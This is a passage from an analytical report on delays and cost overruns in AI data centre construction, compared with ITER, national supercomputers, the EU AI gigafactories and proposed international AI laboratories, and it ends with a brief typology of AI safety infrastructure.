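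They add that nearly all the capacity counted as late was still at the announcement stage, and that no careful forecaster would have expected it in 2026. The developer Energy Abundance announced a 5-gigawatt "Data City" with 300 megawatts to open in 2026, but satellite images show no work on the site. Another developer, Cloudburst, planned 1.2 gigawatts in San Marcos, Texas, with only the first 50 megawatts due in 2026. Some published estimates counted all 1.2 gigawatts as due that year, which would make a 50-megawatt delay look like a 1.2-gigawatt one.

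SemiAnalysis regards a project as serious once it has at least two of land, a source of power and permits, and preferably all three. It forecasts most other projects for 2028 or later. On that basis, it changed its estimate of what the largest cloud companies would build for themselves in North America by the end of the year by only about 1% in the six months to June 2026. Its estimate for buildings that other developers rent out changed by less than 5%.

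The objection to the denominator is a good one, but the steady forecast proves less than Knuhtsen and colleagues suggest, because it may already include a large allowance for delay. If a company promises a site for 2026, SemiAnalysis expects it in 2028, and it opens in 2028, the site is two years late even though the forecast never changed. The 1% figure shows that little happened in those six months to surprise SemiAnalysis, but it doesn't measure whether companies keep their announced dates.

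A count like Sightline's, which includes speculative announcements, is more useful to an outsider who has only an announced date. Someone assessing a site that already has land, power and permits would do better to exclude them.

### What happened to the projects due by mid-2026

The best published test is SynMax's *How Accurate Is Our Data Center Forecasting?*, which starts with a list from 8 September 2025 of 168 projects due to open by the end of June 2026. The dates came from IIR Energy, a data company that works with SynMax. The projects had a combined capacity of 11 gigawatts, but only half of that, 5.5 gigawatts, opened on time.

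Yet about 10 gigawatts opened across the market by the same date, because roughly 5 gigawatts came from projects added to the database after September. Adding up the capacity listed for that date would have overestimated the total by only about 10%, even though the dates were wrong for half of that capacity. The close match may be luck, since projects missing from the database won't necessarily make up for late ones next time. But it contradicts the claim that half of the year's capacity would not open.

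SynMax also compared the listed dates with its own forecasts, which it makes from weekly satellite images of land clearing and building work. Twelve projects had dates before the earliest SynMax thought construction could finish, and eleven of them missed their dates. Of 100 projects with dates earlier than SynMax's median forecast, 66 missed. The average shift in the group was 192 days, which would be an overrun of about 25% on a two-year build.

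That is probably less than the full delay. Projects on the September list had at most ten months to go, and some may already have missed earlier dates. As with Dutch railways, the overrun would look larger if measured against the first announcement.

Everyone in this dispute has a commercial interest. SynMax sells its tracking to investors and suppliers, and its *Datacenter Delays are a $3 Billion Earnings Problem* warns them that late projects threaten their profits. SynMax also scored its own forecasts in the test above. SemiAnalysis sells a rival model to technology companies and investors, so it gains if cheaper forecasts look careless. Marex, which funds the Oxford research programme and employs Wolf, makes its money from commodity and financial trading. These interests are a reason to prefer results to forecasts where results exist.

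SemiAnalysis's most testable claim is that serious projects due in 2026 were "on schedule". Epoch AI's record shows slightly more delay. Amazon, Microsoft and Meta, the experienced builders that SemiAnalysis trusts, each missed Epoch AI's forecast by at least two months. Those delays are small compared with the ones in the headlines, and SemiAnalysis may have allowed for them. Its figures for the end of 2026 can't be properly checked until the year is over.

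Some evidence also suggests that construction is getting faster. SynMax's *Data Center Construction Trends* (2026) used data from 138 American projects and found that build times had fallen by five months for projects that break ground. Builders can get faster and still miss their dates if they promise a bigger improvement than they achieve.

### New Jersey

In March 2025 the developer DataOne set out to deliver the first 50 megawatts of a planned 300-megawatt data centre in New Jersey within four months. The customer was Nebius, which rents out AI computing. DataOne had never built a data centre in the United States. It planned to save time by using precast walls and equipment largely assembled in factories.

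The shell went up very quickly, but installing the cooling and electrical equipment took much longer. Late deliveries from a few suppliers also added two months after the shell was up. In September an executive was still describing the first 50 megawatts as almost finished. Satellite images from mid-December showed workers still installing cooling units for the second half of that capacity, so the site had about 25 megawatts running, while DataOne had promised 100 by the end of the year. Knuhtsen and colleagues estimate that the first 50 megawatts were complete in January or February 2026, after 10 or 11 months.

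In percentage terms, this is as bad as ITER:

| Project | Planned | Actual or current plan | Schedule overrun | Slip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DataOne, first 50 MW | 4 months | 10–11 months | 150–175% | 6–7 months |
| ITER, first operation, from July 2010 | 9.3 years | 23.5–24.4 years | 151–162% | 14–15 years |

The percentages match because DataOne's plan was short. Two months of late deliveries added 50% to a four-month schedule but would have added only 8% to a two-year one. The overrun again depends on the baseline. Under the public targets from March 2025, the 50 megawatts were due by September, about six months later, and the overrun against that schedule is 67–83%.

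A forecaster should therefore be careful about applying one project's percentage delay to another of very different length. ITER's 150% would mean a three-year delay on a two-year data centre, and none of the five gigawatt sites has slipped that far from Epoch AI's forecasts. DataOne's 150% would give the same wrong answer, even though it comes from a data centre. For very short plans, a better guide is how many months such work usually takes. DataOne would have finished early if it had promised a year, and SemiAnalysis considers 10 or 11 months very fast by the industry's standards.

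The rest of the site may be harder to power. DataOne wants to use 400 megawatts of engines from a Norwegian ship-engine maker, but Cleanview reports that DataOne has repeatedly failed to get an air-pollution permit. If the plant does not qualify for a minor-polluter permit, the developer will need a major-polluter permit, which takes years to get.

### Denton, Texas

Core Scientific's campus in Denton was late for more ordinary reasons. The company was preparing buildings there for CoreWeave, another firm that rents out AI chips. In late 2024 Core Scientific expected to start handing over capacity at its CoreWeave sites by the middle of 2025. It then agreed to add 70 megawatts at Denton, ran into permitting problems, and had to redesign equipment for a new generation of Nvidia chips. Its new target was 250 megawatts across the CoreWeave sites by the end of 2025. In mid-2025 it blamed further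 delays on weather and construction.

In October 2025, SemiAnalysis saw that several buildings had no cooling units and warned its clients that the company would miss the target. Epoch AI's data support that warning. Denton's computing capacity was equivalent to about 8,000 Nvidia H100 chips in May 2025 and 40,000 at the end of the year, compared with the roughly 250,000 that Epoch AI expected by the end of June 2026. By late February, it had reached about 130,000.

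Core Scientific could truthfully say that some capacity at Denton was running by mid-2025, even though most of the campus was months behind schedule. A company can easily keep a promise to "begin delivery" by delivering a small first batch, so the date of full capacity is more useful to a forecaster.

### Oracle's campus in New Mexico

Project Jupiter, a site on the Mexican border that Oracle and the developer STACK are planning for OpenAI, could be delayed much longer. Under the public schedule, construction would start in late 2025 and first operations in late 2026. In June 2026 Oracle told investors to expect delivery in the first half of 2027. SemiAnalysis expects first power in 2029.

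The problems began with two gas-fired power plants that would run the campus without the grid. A plant that emits 250 tons of certain pollutants a year needs a much more demanding permit, and the developers applied for limits of 248.90 and 249.97 tons of nitrogen oxides. State officials calculated that the plants could emit up to 521 and 388 tons. In March 2026, after about 7,155 public comments, the officials postponed their decision to July and ordered a hearing.

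Oracle withdrew the applications in April and switched to fuel cells, which should emit only about 37 tons. The fuel cells also need gas, and the only planned supply is a new pipeline. New Mexico's land office had refused to let the pipeline cross state land. Staff at the federal energy regulator then objected that the state's historic preservation office had not signed off on the route. The pipeline company did not resolve the objection in time, so in May the regulator opened a full review and asked for routes that avoid state land. According to Knuhtsen and colleagues, the company has since told the regulator that there is no workable alternative. The contract had called for gas by 15 August 2026.

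If SemiAnalysis is right, work planned to take about one year will take more than three, an overrun of over 200%. However, Epoch AI still projects that the whole campus will be complete in 2028, which is hard to reconcile with first power in 2029. The permit records suggest a long delay, but a political settlement over the route could shorten it.

One pipeline that needs approval from several public bodies can stop a whole campus, much as the French nuclear regulator stopped ITER's assembly in 2022. Most sites avoid this risk by connecting to the grid or an existing gas supply.

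### Cancellations and local opposition

Cancellations were rare among the projects that Sightline follows. Its database listed nine in February 2026, according to Axios' *Global AI data center boom hits delays* (2026), and most troubled projects were late instead. Sightline expected more cancellations because it had counted over ten new proposals in a month for state moratoriums, which would temporarily stop new construction. Residents often blame data centres for rising electricity prices.

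Few of these proposals had affected real projects by the middle of the year. Knuhtsen and colleagues counted moratorium bills in at least 12 states by April. They also found four Indiana counties that had already passed moratoriums, but none of those counties had a data centre. Maine's legislature passed the first statewide ban, but the governor vetoed it, and the state had less than 5 megawatts planned. Opposition more often stops projects that exist only on paper, and usually delays those that already have money and equipment, as in New Mexico.

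Counts of cancellations are probably too low, because developers often withdraw a proposal before a public vote and try again somewhere else. But a cancelled plan does not always mean lost capacity. OpenAI's Stargate programme halted projects in Britain and Norway and, according to MEED, declined to expand the Abilene site. Microsoft then took over the Abilene expansion, and Epoch AI expects the first part to open in September 2027. Whether that expansion counts as cancelled depends on whether a forecaster is tracking OpenAI's plans or construction in Abilene.

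## How far have AI data centres gone over budget?

Nobody has published a reliable average cost overrun for AI data centres. Satellite images can show when a data centre is finished, but not what it cost. In the best-known case, the reported price of a Michigan campus rose from $7 billion to $16 billion, but the two figures probably covered different things. There is better evidence on construction prices, which have risen by roughly 5–15% a year, but construction is only about a third of an AI data centre's cost.

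### What a gigawatt costs

In November 2025 Epoch AI estimated the typical capital cost at $44 billion per gigawatt of server power, with $30 billion for IT hardware and $14 billion for the building, its cooling and electrical equipment, labour and land. Its newer estimate is the $38 billion given earlier, with $26 billion for servers and network and $12 billion for the rest. The decrease probably reflects a change of method more than falling prices. The newer model covers a one-gigawatt site instead of a 100-megawatt one, assumes a newer type of Nvidia server, and updates some prices.

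The cost per gigawatt of total power is lower, because cooling and other equipment use some of the power. With a typical overhead of 30%, a one-gigawatt site can run about 770 megawatts of servers. Those would cost about $34 billion at the older rate and $29 billion at the newer one. Epoch AI's rounded figure in 2025 was closer to $30 billion.

Other estimates vary more. *How much does a GW of data center capacity actually cost* (2025), an Investing.com article, reports estimates of about $35 billion per gigawatt from the broker Bernstein and $50–60 billion from Nvidia. Bernstein thought Nvidia was looking ahead to later generations of chips. OpenAI's *Expanding Stargate to Michigan* (2025) describes plans for over 8 gigawatts at more than $450 billion, or about $56 billion per gigawatt, which is within Nvidia's range. A company that budgeted with Bernstein's figure and then paid Nvidia's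 would record an overrun of 43–71%, even if construction went perfectly.

### Larger projects, higher prices and true overruns

A data centre's reported cost can rise because the project has grown, prices have risen, or the approved project needs more work than its budget allowed for. Suppose a company approves a site with 500 megawatts of servers for $19 billion, the cost at Epoch AI's newer rate. The reported cost would rise for all three reasons if the company then added 100 megawatts, all prices rose by 10%, and the builders spent another $1 billion replacing faulty cooling pipes.

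| Change | Cost after this change alone | Increase |
|---|---|---|
| 100 megawatts more | $22.8 billion | 20% |
| Prices 10% higher | $20.9 billion | 10% |
| Faulty pipes | $20.0 billion | 5% |
| All three together | $26.1 billion | 37% |

A news report would probably give the 37%, but only the pipes are clearly an overrun. The extra 100 megawatts add to the cost because the company is buying more capacity. Whether the price rise counts as an overrun depends on the price index used. If general inflation was 3%, adjusting for it would still leave an overrun of about 7% from the price rise alone, while adjusting with an index of data centre prices would leave none. General inflation is the better choice for judging whether a company can afford its plans, because the company has to pay the extra money whatever caused the increase.

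Much of the growth in headline prices comes from building larger sites. Epoch AI expects Microsoft's Fairwater site to cost over $100 billion when complete, mainly because of its size.

### The Saline Township campus

Related Digital is building a data centre campus in Saline Township, Michigan, for Oracle, which will fill it with computers for OpenAI. Tolomia (2026), in *A data center went from a $7 billion price tag*, treats the project's rise in cost from $7 billion to $16 billion as an example of increases across the industry. Taken at face value, that is an overrun of 129%, almost twice the median overrun for nuclear projects.

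But the $7 billion was a minimum reported by a newspaper, not an approved budget. According to Bridge Michigan, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that the project's value would "top" $7 billion. The Michigan governor's office called the project only "multi-billion-dollar" in *Gov. Whitmer on Stargate Announcement from OpenAI, Oracle, & Related Digital* (2025).

At least five other figures exist for the same campus. Bridge Michigan reports a value of $4.8 billion at the time of the developer's 2025 court settlement with the township. Oladimeji (2026) mentions an initial estimate of $10 billion. According to *Saline data center brings out bigwigs* (Daily Press, 2026), the $16 billion covers only construction and development, and Oracle will spend another $40 billion fitting out the buildings. Oracle later offered a valuation of $43 billion for property tax.

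| Figure | When it appeared | What it covers | Per megawatt of total power |
|---|---|---|---|
| $4.8 billion | October 2025 | Value at the court settlement, contents unclear | $3.5 million |
| Over $7 billion | October 2025 | Press report, contents unclear | Over $5.1 million |
| $10 billion | Reported April 2026 | Initial estimate of development cost | $7.2 million |
| $16 billion | April 2026 | Construction and development | $11.6 million |
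| $56 billion | June 2026 | Construction, development and Oracle's equipment | $40.5 million |
| $43 billion | July 2026 | Oracle's valuation for property tax | $31.1 million |

The campus did not grow enough to explain the increase. In October 2025, Bridge Michigan described three buildings of 550,000 square feet each and 1.4 gigawatts of power. Six months later, ENR's *Oracle's $16B Michigan Data Center Secures Financing as Power Contracts Face Appeals* described the same three buildings, along with a smaller core building, two substations and 1,383 megawatts of power. Higher prices cannot explain much of the increase either. Even if construction prices had risen by 15% in those six months, a $7 billion project would have cost only about $8 billion.

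Most likely, the $7 billion figure was too low, or left something out, from the start. Cleary Gottlieb, a law firm, estimates that the shell of an AI data centre costs roughly $8–14 million per megawatt. The $16 billion figure is within that range, and $7 billion is well below it. In the same week as the Saline announcement, OpenAI and Oracle announced another campus, in the Milwaukee area, valued at $15 billion.

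Some of the $16 billion could still be an overrun. If the $10 billion was a proper budget for the same work, the cost has grown by 60%. Related Digital's spokesperson did not answer Tolomia's questions about the increase, and parts of the project's power contracts are not public. Borrowing may account for some of the increase. Oladimeji reports that the financing includes $14 billion of bonds paying 7.5%, or about $1.05 billion a year in interest. If the $16 billion also covers interest until Oracle starts paying rent, it could include well over $1 billion that a simple construction estimate would omit.

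Some costs may not be included in any of these figures. ENR reports that the campus will rely on battery storage and so will have only 12 emergency generators, where a comparable site would need nearly 600. The local utility will own the batteries, but Oracle will pay for them. Bridge Michigan put their cost at $2 billion, which a fair comparison with a data centre that buys its own generators would have to include. Oracle (2025) also promised to pay for new transmission lines and a substation on the site.

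The tax valuation shows how much a figure can depend on its purpose. It rose ninefold in less than a year, from $4.8 billion to $43 billion, but neither number was a construction budget. Oracle offered the $43 billion valuation when it sought a 50% cut in property taxes for 12 years, according to Michigan Public's *Saline Township approves smaller-than-planned tax breaks for Open AI data center* (2026), and a higher valuation meant a larger tax break. On 14 July 2026 the township board approved the cut on the $4.8 billion valuation instead, which Bridge Michigan calculated would save the project less than $20 million a year rather than $147 million. Three days later the board followed its lawyers' advice and accepted the $43 billion valuation, according to WEMU's *Saline Township reverses course, gives full tax break to Oracle* (2026).

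### How fast prices have risen

The consultancy Turner & Townsend publishes an index of data centre construction costs, excluding the computers. According to its *Data centre construction cost trends*, the cost per watt of an ordinary air-cooled data centre rose by 5.5% in the 2025 index, after rising 9.0% the year before. Construction costs in general rose by 4.2%, so air-cooled data centres became only slightly more expensive relative to other buildings.

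The costs of AI data centres are harder to track because most use liquid cooling, and the consultancy does not yet have broad international data on liquid-cooled buildings. In the United States, it found that they cost 7–10% more than air-cooled ones of similar computing capacity. Mechanical equipment, which includes cooling, makes up 33% of the cost of a liquid-cooled building and 22% of an air-cooled one. Because the total cost is also higher, the mechanical equipment in a liquid-cooled building costs about 60% more. Denser computers need less floor space, so a cheaper building shell offsets some of this extra spending.

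This premium is a one-off difference between two kinds of building. It causes an overrun only if a company budgets for air cooling and then has to switch.

Builders report steeper increases than the index. In the survey of 250 experts for Turner & Townsend's *Data centre construction cost index 2025-2026*, 47% of those who answered on prices said that bids had risen by 6–15% over the past year, and another 21% said they had risen by more. The survey also covers work on AI sites, which may explain part of the gap. Respondents may also remember the highest bids more clearly than the others.

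Iacobacci (2026) reports in *Data Centre boom raises costs across Construction markets* that construction costs in the main American data centre markets are rising at roughly twice the national rate. Developers there compete for electricians and cooling technicians with companies building power plants and transmission lines. Tolomia adds that data centre jobs pay up to 30% more than typical construction work, and that one campus in the Dallas area needs 4,000–5,000 workers, where the largest crews used to number about 750.

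Some steep price rises have little effect on the total cost. Power transformers cost 77% more than in 2019, but Tolomia estimates that further increases would add tens of millions of dollars to the cost of a very large campus. At the 2024 national average of $244,000 an acre, the Saline campus's 250 acres would cost about $61 million, less than half a percent of $16 billion. Even at $3 million an acre, which some land in Northern Virginia now sells for, the land would cost about 5% of that amount.

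Other statistics combine higher prices with a change in what developers build. Tolomia cites figures from ConstructConnect, a construction data company, showing that the average cost per square foot rose 80% in a year, from $534 to $960. The average building also shrank by about 11%, calculated by dividing the average project's cost by its cost per square foot. Developers were probably putting more power and cooling into each square foot, so cost per megawatt is a better measure. The property company JLL expects the global average to rise 6% in 2026, to $11.3 million per megawatt.

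These construction figures exclude the servers. Epoch AI allows $12 billion for everything else at a one-gigawatt site. If that rose by 5.5–15%, the site would cost $0.7–1.8 billion more, or about 2–5% of the total. A 10% rise in the price of servers and network equipment would add $2.6 billion, or about 7%.

Tariffs could cause a rise of that size. In *The Compute Coalition*, a report for the Carnegie Endowment think tank, Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy (2026) considered a 20% American tariff on servers assembled in Taiwan. They assumed buyers would bear 60% of the tariff, which would make those servers 12% more expensive. If that increase applied to all of Epoch AI's $26 billion per gigawatt, it would add about $3.1 billion.

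### Why nobody has a good average

*The Data Center Delivery Problem*, from nPlan, which sells software that forecasts delays, makes the most direct claim about overruns: "a $1 billion facility routinely becomes a $1.3 billion one". The company's analysis draws on 750,000 past project schedules, which are a lot of evidence about delays, but not about costs. "Routinely" could mean half of all projects or just a large minority, and the 30% increase could include additions to the building.

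nPlan's figure of 30% is plausible, since it is close to the average overrun for transport projects. But it is not a measured average for data centres, and nPlan has a reason to choose a high figure because it sells a remedy for overruns.

Better numbers are scarce because companies rarely publish a budget for each site. Large technology companies usually report one capital spending figure for the whole business, which combines spending on new sites, bigger sites and more expensive chips. Publishing a site's budget would also tell contractors how much the company could afford to pay. Phillips-Robins and colleagues had to build their model mainly on public data because much of the relevant information is proprietary.

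The Saline figures became public because the developer sued the township, sold bonds and needed a tax break. A company that builds on its own land with its own cash may never have to reveal its first estimate or final cost. Published cases therefore probably overrepresent sites with outside lenders or local opponents.

Selective reporting could distort the average overrun in either direction, as an invented example shows. Suppose that 15 of 20 sites finish on budget and five cost twice as much as planned, so the true average overrun is 25%. If reporters find figures for all five expensive sites but only five of the others, their average will be 50%. If a consultancy asks owners to volunteer their results, and it hears about all 15 on-budget sites but only one expensive one, its average will be about 6%.

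For data centres, even the direction of the bias is uncertain, because the large cloud companies can absorb an overrun without announcing it.

### Paying more to open sooner

Some owners go over budget deliberately because a late opening would cost them more. Phillips-Robins and colleagues modelled a 100-megawatt American data centre worth about $10 billion to its owner over its life. A one-year delay would reduce that value by $543 million, or more than 5%.

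At full capacity the site would earn nearly $200 million a month, so a year's revenue would far exceed the estimated loss. But a delay mostly postpones the revenue, along with many of the costs, and in the model, money received later is worth less. The owner may also have paid for construction, or be paying interest, while the site earns nothing. The chips usually arrive near the end of construction, so the most expensive equipment does not have to sit idle for the whole delay.

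| Change | Loss of value for a 100 MW site |
|---|---|
| One-year delay | $543 million |
| Electricity costs twice as much | $441 million |
| Loss of state tax incentives | $338 million |
| Three-month delay | $178 million |
| On-site gas turbines cost twice as much | $168 million |

By these estimates, an owner could pay double for gas turbines and still come out slightly ahead if the turbines let the site open three months earlier. At Epoch AI's newer rate, everything except the computers costs about $1.2 billion for 100 megawatts. The owner would therefore roughly break even if that part of the project went about 45% over budget to save a year, or 15% to save three months.

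Kaizen estimates that delay costs $14.2 million a month for a 60-megawatt site, which scales to about $24 million for 100 megawatts. The Carnegie model puts the cost at about $59 million for each of the first three months. Much of the difference is probably because Kaizen's developer loses mainly rent on the building, while the owner in the Carnegie model also loses income from the chips. A developer and its tenant may therefore disagree about how much to spend to avoid a month's delay.

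The building is also a small part of the yearly cost. In Epoch AI's newer model, which spreads the cost of each part over its useful life, a one-gigawatt site costs about $8.5 billion a year, including electricity. A 30% overrun on the $12 billion facility would add $3.6 billion upfront, but only about $470 million a year, or 5.5%. If the servers lasted three years, the total would rise to about $13 billion a year. An owner therefore has more reason to worry about chips becoming obsolete than about a moderate overrun on the building.

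If owners buy time with overtime, second suppliers or temporary generators, the short delays at the largest sites could conceal substantial cost overruns.

The amount an owner should pay to build faster depends on the price of computing. Phillips-Robins and colleagues assume that customers pay $10 an hour for each of Nvidia's GB200 units and that the site sells 70% of its capacity. In their model, a 5% increase in revenue raises the site's value by about 8.5%. If rental prices fell sharply before a site opened, each month saved would be worth less, and an owner who had paid heavily to save time could lose money despite opening on schedule.

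## Are publicly funded AI projects and safety facilities closer to ITER?

Publicly funded AI projects are closer to ITER than commercial data centres are, mainly because governments take a long time to agree on who pays. Once a government orders computers that a manufacturer already makes, construction can be about as quick as in the private sector. Some safety facilities are ordinary offices or software projects, but a data centre that could keep out a hostile state, or a system for verifying an AI treaty, would be the first of its kind.

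### National supercomputers

Aurora, a supercomputer at Argonne National Laboratory near Chicago, was years late. Argonne announced it in April 2015, with delivery planned by the end of 2018 and a planned speed of 180 petaflops (180 million billion calculations a second). The design depended on an Intel processor that did not exist yet. According to The Next Platform (2023), trouble with Intel's manufacturing process helped lead to the cancellation of the design in March 2018 and of the processor that July.

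Intel then promised a different machine, capable of an exaflop, which the Argonne Leadership Computing Facility expected by the end of 2021. Its chips were late too. The first parts arrived in November 2021, according to Argonne National Laboratory's *Argonne installs final components of Aurora supercomputer*, and technicians installed the last in June 2023. Tom's Hardware's *Aurora supercomputer is now fully operational, available to researchers* reports that Aurora reached an exaflop in May 2024. The laboratory opened it to all researchers in January 2025.

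| Plan | Planned duration | Overrun until installed (June 2023) | Overrun until open to researchers (January 2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2015 to end of 2018 | 44 months | 123% | 166% |
| March 2019 to end of 2021 | 33 months | 55% | 112% |

Installation is the fairer comparison because both plans gave a delivery date. Even so, Aurora's 123% overrun against its first plan is not far below ITER's 151–162% to first operation. The scope also changed, since the finished machine is more than five times as fast as the one Argonne announced in 2015.

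Aurora's cost is harder to judge. The first design was priced at $200 million and the exaflop machine at $500 million, but The Next Platform reports that Intel took a $300 million write-off in 2021. AnandTech's *Intel Reports Q4 2021 and FY 2021 Earnings* interpreted a charge in Intel's accounts as a penalty for late delivery, in effect a partial refund. If so, the government may have paid only about $200 million and Intel's shareholders the rest, in which case a study of public budgets would show no overrun.

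Isambard-AI, at the University of Bristol in England, went much better. The government confirmed the funding in late 2023, and the machine opened on 17 July 2025. University of Bristol's *Inside the UK's most powerful AI supercomputer* contrasts this with the three to five years such machines usually take. It cost £225 million to build, plus £75 million to run for five years, according to TechFinitive's *UK unveils its AI supercomputer*. A year after the launch, University of Bristol's *One year on, UK's most powerful AI supercomputer is driving breakthroughs* still gave the cost as £225 million. Because the university compares the project with other machines rather than with a promised date, this is better evidence that it was built quickly than that it was finished on schedule.

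JUPITER, at the Jülich research centre in Germany, falls between these two cases. In 2019 the EU was aiming for an exaflop machine in 2022–23, according to Data Center Dynamics. The EU's supercomputing body chose Jülich as the site in June 2022, with €500 million to buy and run the machine. Germany's chancellor inaugurated JUPITER in September 2025, and it reached an exaflop that November, almost two years after the end of that target period. But the EU had set the target before it had a site or a supplier, so it was more an ambition than a baseline schedule.

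The main difference between the three projects seems to be whether the chips were ready. Isambard-AI and most of JUPITER use the same Nvidia chip, which was already on sale when the builders needed it. A smaller part of JUPITER, which depends on a new European processor, was still missing at the inauguration. Aurora twice depended on unproven Intel chips. Data Center Dynamics reported that Frontier, another American exaflop machine, raised no such concern because its chips came from AMD, and the US energy department expected it to overtake Aurora.

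Size is a weaker explanation for Aurora's delay. Aurora has 63,744 graphics processors, about twelve times as many as Isambard-AI, but installing them took only about a year and a half. Most of the delay came before the first parts arrived. Isambard-AI's builders did save time on the building by using modular data centre techniques (insideHPC, *£225M HPE-NVIDIA ‘Isambard-AI’ Supercomputer Launched in UK*, 2025). They also let early users work on a small first phase while the main site was under construction.

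All three owners were public, so public ownership alone cannot explain why Aurora was so late. A government that buys a proven product can expect results like those of a commercial data centre, but one that uses its purchase to help develop a new chip takes on the risk of a first-of-a-kind project. That may be reasonable, since part of a national laboratory's job is to try new designs, but the schedule should allow for the added risk.

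### The EU's AI gigafactories

The EU wants private consortia to build up to seven "AI gigafactories", large data centres for training and running AI models, for about €30 billion in total. When the European Commission announced the scheme in February 2025, it planned a €20 billion fund for up to five sites (ERA Portal Austria, 2025). The increase to €30 billion comes mostly from the added sites, because the cost per site rose only from €4 billion to about €4.3 billion.

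The new total looks realistic. Open Future's *The EU has launched a call for tenders for AI Gigafactories* (2026) reports that four sites need at least 75,000 AI chips each, and three need at least 100,000 each. With 72 chips in a 100-kilowatt rack, the computers would need about 105 megawatts at each smaller site and 140 at each larger one. At Epoch AI's $38 billion per gigawatt, all seven sites would cost roughly €27 billion. That leaves only about a tenth of the budget for contingency, but the budget does not look far too low. The sites would also be small by American standards, since Amazon's New Carlisle campus already has about seven times as much computing power as one of the larger gigafactories would.

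The timetable has been less reliable, although nobody has started building.

| Step | Earlier date | Later date |
|---|---|---|
| Formal call for bids | Early 2026 | 30 July 2026 |
| Bids due for up to three larger sites | 12 November 2026 | 3 December 2026 |
| Bids due for the other sites | 12 November 2026 | 4 February 2027 |

The early-2026 date was itself a postponement, according to Table.Media's *AI Gigafactories* (2025). Economía Digital's *Europa amplía el plazo para las gigafactorías de IA* (2026) reported that in October, three weeks before the original deadline, the Commission had received no bids and moved the deadline to 3 December. Bidders for large contracts often wait until the last days, so the lack of bids is only weak evidence that companies had lost interest. The deadline was then extended again because member states needed more time to finish their national budget procedures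 and commit money, according to EuroHPC JU's *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (2026). This extension is more revealing than the October one because ITER's members have caused delays in the same way.

The official plan is to choose the winning AI gigafactory bids in early 2027 and have the sites running within 18 months, according to EuroHPC JU's *The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking launches the AI Gigafactories Call* (2026). Euronews' *EU opens call for seven 'gigafactories' to train AI technologies* (2026) gives the target as mid-2028. That target is already doubtful for the sites whose bids are due in February 2027. If officials take three months to judge those bids, they will choose the winners in May 2027, and the 18 months will end in November 2028.

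Eighteen months is possible for a project that already has land, power and permits. OpenAI's Abilene campus took 16 months from land clearing to first operation. But a consortium could also meet the target with a small first phase, as Core Scientific did at Denton. ITPro's *Applications open for EU AI gigafactories* describes two phases, with much more capacity added in the second. Most of the EU's money for that expansion depends on a budget that starts in 2028, which the EU has not yet adopted.

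Once construction starts, the gigafactories should be much less like ITER. Open Future's *The shaky sovereignty bet behind the EU’s AI Gigafactories* (2026) explains that the EU and member states will promise to buy computing time once it is available, instead of paying for construction. The EU can contribute at most 17% of the cost of the computing equipment, and member states must at least match that amount. A consortium whose €4.5 billion site goes 30% over budget would therefore have to find the extra €1.35 billion itself, which gives it a strong reason to control costs. At ITER, the members' governments have to pay for such increases.

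The same arrangement also makes it more likely that some sites will never be built, because a consortium that expects to lose money can decline to bid or withdraw. Creative Collaboration's *EU AI gigafactory plan stumbles as delays alienate partners* (2026) reported in June that interest had narrowed from about 70 companies to about 10 groups. That fall exaggerates the loss of interest, partly because companies joined forces and each country was limited to one bid. Still, the German retailer Schwarz Group was reportedly losing enthusiasm because of the slow process and was building its own data centre near Berlin. For the gigafactories, getting four sites instead of seven should concern a forecaster more than a fourfold cost increase.

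### A CERN or ITER for AI

Several researchers have proposed that governments run an AI laboratory together. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) suggested an "AI Safety Project" modelled on ITER and the physics laboratory CERN. It would give safety researchers from many countries access to large computers and advanced models. *Multinational AGI Consortium* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) proposed a body that would be the only institution in the world allowed to develop advanced AI. Its members would ban such work everywhere else. The Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, set out a plan for a joint European laboratory in *Building CERN for AI* (2025).

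Under these proposals, member states would share the cost, control and results, as they do in ITER. That would almost certainly bring two of ITER's causes of delay, divided ownership and dependence on national budgets. Before anyone could order chips, members would have to agree on a site, their shares and who may use the results. The United States and the Soviet Union first discussed what became ITER in 1985, and the members signed the agreement in 2006. Even the EU, whose members already share laws and institutions, took almost 18 months to go from announcing the gigafactories to asking for bids.

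CERN's history is more encouraging. Its founders signed their convention in 1953 and had a first accelerator running in 1957. Its largest machine, the Large Hadron Collider, had a budget of 2.6 billion Swiss francs when CERN's members approved it in the 1990s. A 2001 review found that the accelerator would cost about 480 million francs more, an overrun of roughly 18%, and the collider started in 2008 instead of 2005. Those are ordinary results for a large project, although the collider, like ITER, was a novel machine backed by many countries.

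One likely reason is that CERN's members pay mostly in cash, in proportion to national income, and one organisation designs the accelerator and places most of the contracts. ITER's members make the parts themselves. The comparison does not prove that cash contributions prevent overruns, because CERN already had a site, staff and tunnels when it began the collider, and a new AI laboratory would have none of these. But an AI laboratory could easily be funded in cash. Its members would all be buying similar racks from the same few companies, so there is little reason for each to supply a different part.

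Some problems would be worse than at ITER. Computer chips become outdated much faster than magnets, so a laboratory that spent four years negotiating would have to redo its plans for power and cooling. Hausenloy and colleagues also want their consortium to be highly secure. It would need to admit scientists from rival countries while protecting its models from those countries' spies. Neither CERN nor ITER has had to do that on the same scale.

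Nobody has built an international laboratory for frontier AI, so any forecast of its cost or opening date relies on analogy. The computers could probably arrive within two or three years of an order. The negotiations could take from about two years to twenty, and CERN and ITER are too few cases to predict where in that range an AI laboratory would fall.

### Types of safety infrastructure

"Safety infrastructure" covers facilities that have little in common as construction projects. Each of the four main types needs its own reference class.

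| Type | Suitable reference class | Completed examples in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Government testing institutes | New public organisations | Several |
| Data centres hardened against theft by states | Secure government buildings | None known for frontier AI at the highest security level |
| Containment and monitoring inside companies | IT projects | Some systems in use |
| Hardware and inspections for verifying agreements | First-of-a-kind systems | None |

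### Government testing institutes

A testing institute consists mainly of people, and governments have created several quickly. Britain announced £100 million for an AI taskforce in April 2023, turned it into a permanent institute that November, and published results from its first tests of AI models the following May. The United States announced its own institute in November 2023, and Congress gave it $10 million for its first year. Both have since changed priorities and been renamed, the British one as the AI Security Institute and the American one as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

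An institute with a fixed annual budget seldom overspends. If hiring is slow or salaries are higher than planned, it tests fewer models instead. A useful forecast would therefore estimate how many people will work there after a year and how many tests they will finish. A change of government can also affect an institute more than any construction problem would. ITER's record provides almost no information about these risks.

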